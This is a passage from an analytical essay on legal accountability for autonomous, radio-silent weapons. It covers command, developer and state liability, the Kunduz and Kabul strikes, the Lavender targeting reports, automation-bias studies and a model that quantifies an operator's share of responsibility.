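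But a prosecutor doesn't have to treat the drone as the subordinate, because the people who chose its target and loaded its mission are the commander's subordinates. If they deliberately sent it at a hospital, they committed a crime, and a commander who knowingly let them do it is liable whether or not anyone could have called the drone back. Article 28 doesn't apply if no human under the commander's authority committed a crime, but that is also true of artillery strikes.

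The objection about knowledge is harder to answer. The Yugoslav tribunal held that commanders need to investigate only once they receive information alarming enough to put them "on notice of the risk". Human Rights Watch infers that a weapon could commit several violations before anyone had a duty to stop it. With silent weapons that duty could take much longer to arise, because the army receives no pictures of their mistakes and its commanders may never be put on notice.

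The ICC's test is probably stricter, because its judges have read "should have known" as requiring commanders to take active steps to find out what their forces are doing. On that reading, a commander who launches silent weapons for months and never sends anything to look at the results would struggle to claim ignorance of a crew's crimes.

Some lawyers want to make negligence a crime in these cases. Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who acquire a weapon would be held responsible for failures they could have foreseen. There is some precedent for punishing negligence. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence because he had passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. Crootof, who cites this case, notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecution for negligent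 war crimes.

Crootof nevertheless opposes the idea, arguing that fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, that prosecutions would look political, and that it would be hard to justify punishing carelessness with one kind of weapon but not with another equally harmful one. The worry about political prosecutions is serious, but one reason to treat silent weapons differently is that an officer who launches one gives up the usual chances to correct a mistake, since the weapon chooses its own target with nobody watching. It seems fair to demand more care before launch, as the law does of people who transport explosives.

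Strict criminal liability would go further by allowing courts to convict people who had taken every reasonable care. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* that there are better ways to deal with war crimes involving AI.

### The developer

A programmer who deliberately makes a drone attack ambulances is liable, as Schmitt and Human Rights Watch accept. Other developers are hard to convict because they usually finish their work before anyone chooses a target, and because the ICC can generally convict someone of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. A company that sells recognition software to make money doesn't meet that test just because it suspects what the buyer will do.

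Families could sue the developer instead. Human Rights Watch focuses on American law because it is unusually favourable to plaintiffs, and finds that families would probably lose even there. The American military is immune from claims over combat or harm in foreign countries. Its contractors are also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the contractor didn't hide a known danger. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, the manufacturer of the ship's air defence system escaped liability because the claim arose from combat.

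Even without immunity, the family would have to prove a defect. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, because working brakes don't fail. It can't infer one from a civilian's death, because a weapon that works perfectly may lawfully kill a civilian near a military target. The family would have to show what the drone was aiming at, and a radio-silent drone sends back no record of that.

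The company that made the computer is even further from the killing. Nvidia denies selling its modules in Russia and says it can't track those that resellers pass on, The Insider reports. Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of module in a Russian cruise missile, and its markings show it was made after sweeping export restrictions began. Export controls are a more realistic way to reach the resellers, because selling a general-purpose computer isn't a war crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticizes the UN expert group's report for assigning no responsibility to the technology companies that build autonomous weapons. That criticism is fair for firms that write targeting software, but much less so for a firm whose chips also run warehouse robots.

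### The state

A state can be liable even if no individual is guilty. A claimant must show that the conduct counts as the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The first is easy to show when a state's army launches the weapon. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that the acts of a state's organs count as the state's conduct, whether a human or a machine carried them out.

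Proving a violation is harder, because many rules on attack require reasonable care, and an army can take such care and still kill civilians. If a carefully planned strike hits a bus by mistake, lawyers may disagree about whether the state has broken the law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, attributes such difficulties to older uncertainties about mistakes in war, not to AI.

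In a 2016 article, Crootof proposes that states pay for serious violations of the law of war, or "war torts", whether or not anyone committed a crime. Liability for autonomous weapons would be strict, meaning a state would have to pay even if it had been careful. Crootof gives two main reasons. It is nearly impossible to prove that someone was careless in designing or using such a complex machine. Strict liability also gives states a reason to use dangerous weapons less often, which they lack if they can avoid paying by being careful.

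In a later article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes that states should pay for lawful but unintended harm to civilians as well. At present nobody is liable for such harm, however many die.

Strict liability is well suited to silent weapons because the family would have to prove only whose drone it was and that it unlawfully killed their relative, not what the drone detected. Wreckage can often show whose drone it was. But if the strict rule covered only autonomous weapons, a state could claim that its drone had been flying to preset coordinates, and the family would again have to argue about the drone's software. The broader 2022 proposal avoids this problem because the state would pay in either case.

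Compensation may not satisfy people who want someone blamed. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, but it never admitted fault, and nobody in the navy was publicly punished. Human Rights Watch argues that victims are entitled to a system that punishes the guilty and deters others, and that paying victims without establishing fault neither punishes nor deters.

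Crootof thinks states may resist blame more than paying. If a war tort carried no suggestion of crime, more states might accept responsibility. That seems plausible for the United States, which paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But Human Rights Watch is right that a payment can't replace a trial where someone was guilty. A rich state might treat payments as a running cost and keep making the same mistake.

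### The gas station and a lawful fuel depot

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia, "Who intended those deaths?", but a prosecutor may not need to answer that question. If the investigators are right, people chose a gas station and sent an armed drone to it. Intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object is a crime under the Rome Statute even if the attack misses. The charge would therefore be the same whether a pilot steered the drone or it picked out the propane tanks by itself, and it doesn't matter that the drone hit a wall before reaching them.

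The prosecutor would have to prove that the gas station was civilian and that whoever chose it as a target knew this. A gas station can become a lawful target if it fuels army vehicles, and the defence might claim that the planners believed it did. Launch orders and intelligence reports would then matter much more than pictures from the drone.

A charge for the deaths themselves would be harder to prove, but a court might well find that the planners knew deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. Anyone who sends explosives towards propane tanks at a working gas station in a city in the afternoon can expect people to be there.

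The remaining obstacles have little to do with autonomy. The ICC can try war crimes committed in Ukraine, but Russia isn't a member and is very unlikely to hand over its officers. The families can also seek compensation from Russia as a state. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a register of claims for damage caused by the invasion, but the register doesn't pay compensation.

Now suppose the planners had chosen a military fuel depot. They had recent photographs, expected few if any civilian deaths and used a drone that had done well in tests. The drone hits a building on the way and kills the same three people. The planners didn't direct an attack at civilians, so they are probably not guilty of anything. Their commander isn't liable under Article 28, because no subordinate committed a crime. If the precautions were adequate, Russia probably didn't violate the rules on attack either. Nobody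 could be prosecuted, and the families would not be owed compensation under those rules.

That is a gap, but autonomy didn't create it. The families would be in the same position if a careful pilot had hit the building by accident or an artillery shell had fallen short.

A liability gap due more to autonomy appears if the drone gets past the building, misidentifies a restaurant's propane tanks as the depot's, and attacks them. The tanks are a civilian object, but no human chose them as the target. If a pilot had chosen them, a court could at least ask whether the pilot knew what they were.

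| What happened | Are individuals criminally liable? | Is the state liable under the rules on attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Planners knowingly chose a civilian gas station; the drone hit a building | Yes, the planners, and a commander who ordered or knowingly allowed it | Yes |
| Planners chose a lawful depot, knowing that the drone often hit buildings | Disputed, because this may be only recklessness | Probably, for inadequate precautions |
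| Planners chose a lawful depot with care; the drone hit a building | No | Probably not |
| Planners chose a lawful depot with care; the drone attacked a restaurant's tanks | Probably not | Disputed |

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a pilot who honestly mistook the restaurant for the depot wouldn't be guilty either. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the idea that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, must always leave accountability gaps. Bo was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who favours using autonomous weapons. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubted that he and Bo would ever agree about the weapons' potential.

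The comparison with honest pilots is only partly sound, because not every pilot's mistake is honest and a court can test a pilot's explanation. With the silent drone, a court can test only the decisions people made before launch. Human Rights Watch has therefore identified a real gap in liability, though a narrower one than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. The gap arises only when the target is lawful, the planning is careful and the machine makes a choice that nobody foresaw. The strike in Zaporizhzhia falls outside it because, as the investigators describe the strike, the target was not lawful.

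### What investigators would have to work with

Several of these cases could look identical from the outside, with a wrecked drone, a damaged building and three dead people. Investigators without a video feed would need other evidence to tell the cases apart.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch orders and intelligence reports | Who chose the target and what they believed about it | The attacker |
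| Mission file | The route, area, time limits and permitted targets | The attacker; part of it may survive in the drone |
| Test results | How often the weapon fails, and who knew | The attacker and the developer |
| Wreckage | The type of drone, where it hit and whether it had an antenna | Whoever controls the crash site |
| Readable code and stored images | The planned route and what the drone could recognise | Whoever controls the crash site |
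| Witnesses and security cameras | The last seconds, seen from outside | People nearby |

The attacked side usually holds the physical evidence, but the attacker holds most of the evidence that would prove a guilty mind. In a case between states, judges can partly compensate for the missing evidence. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice allowed more use of circumstantial evidence where one state had exclusive control of the territory where the events took place. A criminal court has less freedom, since it can't convict an officer merely because the officer's government withholds evidence.

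Ukrainian investigators were fortunate that some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, as Meduza reports, and that the computers weren't encrypted. If they had been, the investigators would have had only a commercial computer and a drone without an antenna, which could also be the remains of a drone that flew to preset coordinates. A self-destruct charge might have destroyed the computer as well.

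Armies have good reasons to make a drone's software unreadable to an enemy and to fit the drone with a self-destruct mechanism. An enemy who can read the software may copy it or learn how to fool it. A self-destruct mechanism protects passers-by and could help a silent weapon comply with the UN expert group's December 2025 draft, but it could also destroy the best evidence of why the drone went astray.

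One remedy would be to require every weapon to keep a record. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a continuous archive of a system's functions, its sequence of decisions and its operators' inputs, which lawyers could review afterwards. But they also want field supervisors to stay in contact with the system, which is impossible if the weapon is radio-silent and has no other link. Such a weapon would have to carry its archive on board, and the archive would have to survive the explosion.

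Even if engineers solved that problem with a crash-proof recorder, the attacker usually couldn't retrieve it from enemy territory, and the enemy couldn't read it if the attacker had encrypted it. The recorder would then help nobody unless a neutral body held the key. Nayak and colleagues' scoring system for cyber weapons gives full marks for auditing only if someone outside the unit that used the weapon can review the log. An army at war might not trust any outsider with a key to its targeting software, especially if the enemy could keep the recorder after the investigation.

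Records kept off the drone would be easier to require because they add no weight and need no transmission. Before each launch, the army could store a sealed copy of the mission file, the software version, the latest target photographs and the names of those who approved them. After a suspicious strike, investigators could run the same software on pictures of the area to see whether it tended to confuse a restaurant's tanks with a depot's. The result would show what the drone was likely to do, but could not confirm what happened in that strike.

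An onboard recorder could also show that, if it survived and investigators could read it. Together with the sealed file, it would close most of the gap in evidence between a silent strike and one with a video feed. But it wouldn't make anyone liable where the law holds nobody responsible. If the file showed careful planning and the recorder showed that the drone had mistaken a restaurant for a depot, the families would know why their relatives died, but there would probably still be nobody to prosecute.

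## Whether human approval produces accountability in practice

Critics of radio-silent weapons assume that a person who looks at each target and approves the strike can be held accountable for it afterwards. Proponents can agree that this accountability would be valuable but doubt that it happens. If wartime approval is mostly a formality and armies rarely punish anyone even when their own people were watching, then an army that uses radio-silent weapons loses less accountability than critics suppose.

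### The signature and the crumple zone

In his Lieber Institute article, Carey argues that operators who approve targets in seconds are often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He adds that a safeguard that survives only in ideal conditions is worse than none, which seems too strong. He concedes that fibre-optic drones can keep an operator connected despite jamming, and that armies can still deliberate over attacks in uncontested areas. A safeguard that works in those cases is worth having. It would be worse than none only if it made people careless elsewhere, for example if testers let a weak program through because they expected the operator to catch its mistakes.

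The person who approves an attack may also be blamed if it goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, and the operators had made things worse. But managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators. An operator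 who approves a strike from a picture that software has selected and labelled is in much the same position.

Elish also mentions the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Police found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But her job was to spend hours monitoring a machine that nearly always works correctly, and people are bad at that kind of task.

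Erich Riesen, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, argues in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* that one advantage of autonomous weapons is that they shift culpability from one person, probably a very young adult, to a team of developers, testers and decision-makers. This would be fairer to the young adult, but it would again be difficult to work out which member of the team went wrong.

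### A hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The attack killed 42 people by the charity's count: 14 staff, 24 patients and four caretakers (Stars and Stripes, *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan*, 2016). No machine chose the target, and the crew was aboard the aircraft, supporting troops on the ground.

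The crew meant to hit an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away. CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, said that neither the crew nor the ground force realised during the attack that the building was a medical facility. Its investigators blamed human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures, and said that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, had told reporters that the gunship's electronics failed in flight, so it could not send video or exchange electronic messages.

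Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The investigators didn't call this a war crime, reasoning that the label is usually reserved for intentional acts. One officer was suspended from command and ordered out of the country, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two to retraining (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital*, 2016). Nobody faced a court martial, and the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry (Eckel, *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined*, 2016).

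### A family car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, US forces fired a missile at a parked Toyota Corolla in the city, killing three men and seven children. One of the men, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had driven the car that day.

*General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a CENTCOM briefing transcript, describes a strike in which the humans had ample time to look. McKenzie said that intelligence had warned of an attack involving a white Corolla. Up to six drones were watching a suspect compound when a white Corolla arrived, and the strike team followed it for about eight hours. The team mistook the things men were loading into the boot for explosives. A large fireball when the missile hit seemed to confirm this, but the most likely cause was a propane tank behind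 the car.

McKenzie said that he was "fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome". The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found no violation of the law. It attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

In December the Pentagon said it expected nobody to be held personally accountable. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*, two senior commanders, including McKenzie, had reviewed the findings and recommended no punishments. Steven Kwon, the head of Ahmadi's aid group, asked how the military could wrongly kill ten people "and hold no one accountable in any way".

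### What the investigators had to work with

Accountability involves consequences as well as an explanation, and on consequences, Kunduz and Kabul support the proponents' case. Humans were fully involved in both attacks, which together killed 52 people, and no one was prosecuted. However, neither case fits Elish's pattern very well. After Kunduz, the penalties reached a general, whom the army removed from command, according to Stars and Stripes. After Kabul, the blame fell on McKenzie and no one below him, and he was not disciplined.

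Human approval did more to help investigators explain what had happened. The Kunduz investigators interviewed over 65 witnesses, including members of the aircrew and people at every level of command. The Kabul inquiry questioned 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. Each of them could describe what they had seen and how they had interpreted it. If a radio-silent weapon had selected the Corolla, nobody could have told the investigators why.

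Recordings also helped show what the Kabul strike team had missed. The team had reported two adult men at the scene, but when it reviewed the footage after hearing of civilian deaths, it found partly hidden figures moving in the compound. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) says the team's mistakes included failing to notice a child just before the strike.

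Much of this information was hard for the public to obtain. US commanders defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks. The footage came out only after the New York Times sued, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022). The newspaper also sued to obtain 66 partly redacted pages, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). The published Kunduz report left out the names of those involved. Human approval therefore meant that investigators could identify the decision-makers, but the families could not.

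Proponents can also point out that the Kabul footage came from surveillance drones, not from the missile. An army could watch a silent weapon's target in the same way and get a similar recording without anyone approving the strike, but the army would still lack the witnesses. Both cases were probably examined more closely than most human-approved strikes, because a large charity and a major newspaper kept asking questions.

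### Twenty seconds a target

No software recommended the targets in Kunduz or Kabul. Israel's reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza is a better test of Carey's charge. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army had used it to mark people as suspected militants. According to their figures, cited in Fortune (2024), Lavender marked about 37,000 people and was around 90 per cent accurate.

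Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which a source says that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, using the time to check that the target was male. Common Dreams quotes an officer called B. from the same investigation, who claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

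The check B. describes could hardly have caught the mistake that mattered most, which was marking a male civilian as a fighter. A voice on an intercepted call may show that someone is a man, but a male teacher wrongly marked as a fighter would pass. If 10 per cent of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, the mistake affected 3,700 people.

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF, Israel's military, denies using AI to identify militants. It calls the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds this account at least partly compatible with the officers' account. If the military is truthfully describing its rules and the officers are truthfully describing what they did, then independent review was required but mostly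 not carried out.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully verify reports about the military's AI use unless the military opens its systems, so outsiders can't settle whether human approval produces accountability in practice. However, Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would make a proper human check more important.

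Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts could complete in 39 eight-hour days. Opinio Juris argues that Lavender's output could have been a useful starting point if Israel had employed enough analysts to investigate each name further. So if the officers' account is right, the army chose to check quickly, whereas a drone operator with a moving vehicle on the screen cannot choose to take longer.

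### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested it in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had been trained to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a chatbot. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, while those who had unaltered advice scored about 85 per cent.

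The doctors were trained, had over an hour, and were not under fire. However, the trial was small, and a chatbot that argues for a diagnosis may be more persuasive than a targeting system that draws a box around a vehicle.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to the one a weapon's operator faces. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which kind an unmarked image was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. The participants were students and online volunteers, not soldiers. It is also reasonable to defer to a second opinion when one's own memory is shaky, and nobody had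 told them that the advice was worthless. An operator whose army doesn't publish its software's error rate would likewise not know how reliable the software's advice was.

Earlier work by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn suggests that people's knowledge of AI affects how much they rely on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among those who knew most. Again, the participants were members of the public, so the size of the effect among trained crews is uncertain.

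ARI gives an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet after its operator had less than ten seconds to react. The army then ordered crews to keep launchers on standby, so that a human would have to take a deliberate step before anything fired. An officer later ordered the launchers to ready status as a preparation, which triggered an automatic engagement that brought down another friendly aircraft. That order was the step meant to keep a human in charge, but the officer either did not know or did not remember what it would do.

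### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to put a number on how much an operator contributes. For a weapon that classifies objects and lets a human make the final decision, their formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

*Y* is the machine's verdict on an object, *Z* is whether the object is attacked, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is an outsider's uncertainty about whether a given object will be attacked, and H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the outsider learns the machine's verdict. The score is 0 if the verdict always determines whether the object is attacked, which means the human has contributed nothing, and 1 if the verdict provides no information about that.

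Suppose software examines 1,000 objects and recommends attacking 200. The operator approves 198 of those and never attacks an object the software rejected. Since 19.8 per cent of objects are attacked, the uncertainty about whether a given object is attacked, H(Z), is about 0.718 bits. No uncertainty remains for the objects the software rejects. For the fifth it recommends, the 1 per cent chance of refusal leaves 0.081 bits, so the average uncertainty once the recommendation is known, H(Z | Y), is about 0.016 bits. The operator's share of the total uncertainty is therefore 0.016 / 0.718, or about 2 per cent.

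| Recommendations approved, out of 200 (invented) | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0% |
| 198 | about 2% |
| 160 | about 23% |
| 100 | about 43% |

A silent weapon scores zero on the same measure, because its own decision always determines the outcome. An army that replaced the operator in the second row with a silent weapon would lose 2 percentage points of human influence over which objects it attacks.

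Douer and Meyer also modelled an ideally rational operator. The operator's share drops below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and it is close to zero at three times. It makes little difference whether the human must approve each attack or can only veto it. These are best-case figures, since the model ignores time pressure and assumes that the operator knows how reliable the machine is and has a separate source of information. The share rises if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad a mistaken attack would be, because the operator then has a reason to overrule a machine that is better at recognising targets.

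The score alone doesn't show whether an operator is exercising judgement or approving recommendations automatically. An operator who refused half the recommendations by tossing a coin would score 43 per cent, while one who studied every picture carefully and agreed with the software because it was right would score near zero. The score does show how unfair it can be to hold the operator solely to blame, which is also Elish's concern.

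### Whether approval can be improved

ARI accepts nearly everything the proponents say about rubber-stamping. It says that operators in fast-paced fighting approve rather than decide, and it expects modern AI to make this worse. But it wants Congress to improve approval through its minimum of five seconds, operators who understand the targeting system and the situation, screens that show the basis for a recommendation, and a certificate for each system that lists its known failures.

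Some faults in human review can be fixed. Lavender's reviewers could have had more time and checked more than whether the target was male. Douer and Meyer's model also supports giving reviewers an independent source of information, since a human who sees only what the machine has selected can add very little. But more time alone would not have helped in Kabul, where the strike team had eight hours and six drones, and each new observation strengthened the belief it had started with. The inspector general therefore recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike.

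Objectors add that radio silence removes the chance to improve, because people cannot learn to identify targets better if nobody sees them. The aftermath of the Kunduz strike partly supports this. The investigation depended on being able to ask the crew what had happened, and it led to new training for over 9,000 people and a review of the whole targeting process.

But one of the fixes after Kunduz was to load the list of protected sites into aircraft before flight, so that crews would rely less on messages after take-off. This form of prior control would work just as well in a silent weapon. Armies can also retrain recognition software on test ranges. Without a separate observer, however, a silent weapon's strike gives no one the chance to notice that the target wasn't what they thought it was. The objectors' claim is therefore right about learning from actual strikes but too strong about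 improvement in general.

A live link lets a human judge, but it may also get a crew killed, a risk that Lavender's reviewers didn't face. If the human then approves whatever the software proposes, the crew has taken that risk for almost nothing. An army that wants to justify keeping the link should be able to show that its operators catch mistakes.

### The figures that would decide it

The most useful figures would be how often operators reject a machine's wrong recommendations and how often they reject its right ones. In the earlier village example, a human who caught nine in ten false flags raised the share of correct flags from about 31 to 82 per cent. A human who catches only one in ten raises it to about 33 per cent, a gain that barely justifies the radio transmission needed for human approval.

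Armies could measure this in exercises. Airport security services already run a similar test on screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. An army could slip known errors into a queue of simulated targets, then vary the time allowed, the workload and the operator's training. If operators caught few of the errors whatever the army changed, that would be strong evidence against ARI's reply. If they caught many more with an extra minute or a second camera, the proponents would have to explain why an army shouldn't provide these wherever it safely can.

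A catch rate would not measure what happens after a wrongful strike. A study of that would need to compare many suspected wrongful strikes in which a human saw the target with many in which no human did, and count how often an inquiry found the cause, how often anyone was penalized and how often the families received an explanation. Kunduz and Kabul suggest that the two groups would differ greatly in how often the cause was found and only slightly in how often anyone was penalized, but two American cases can't establish either.
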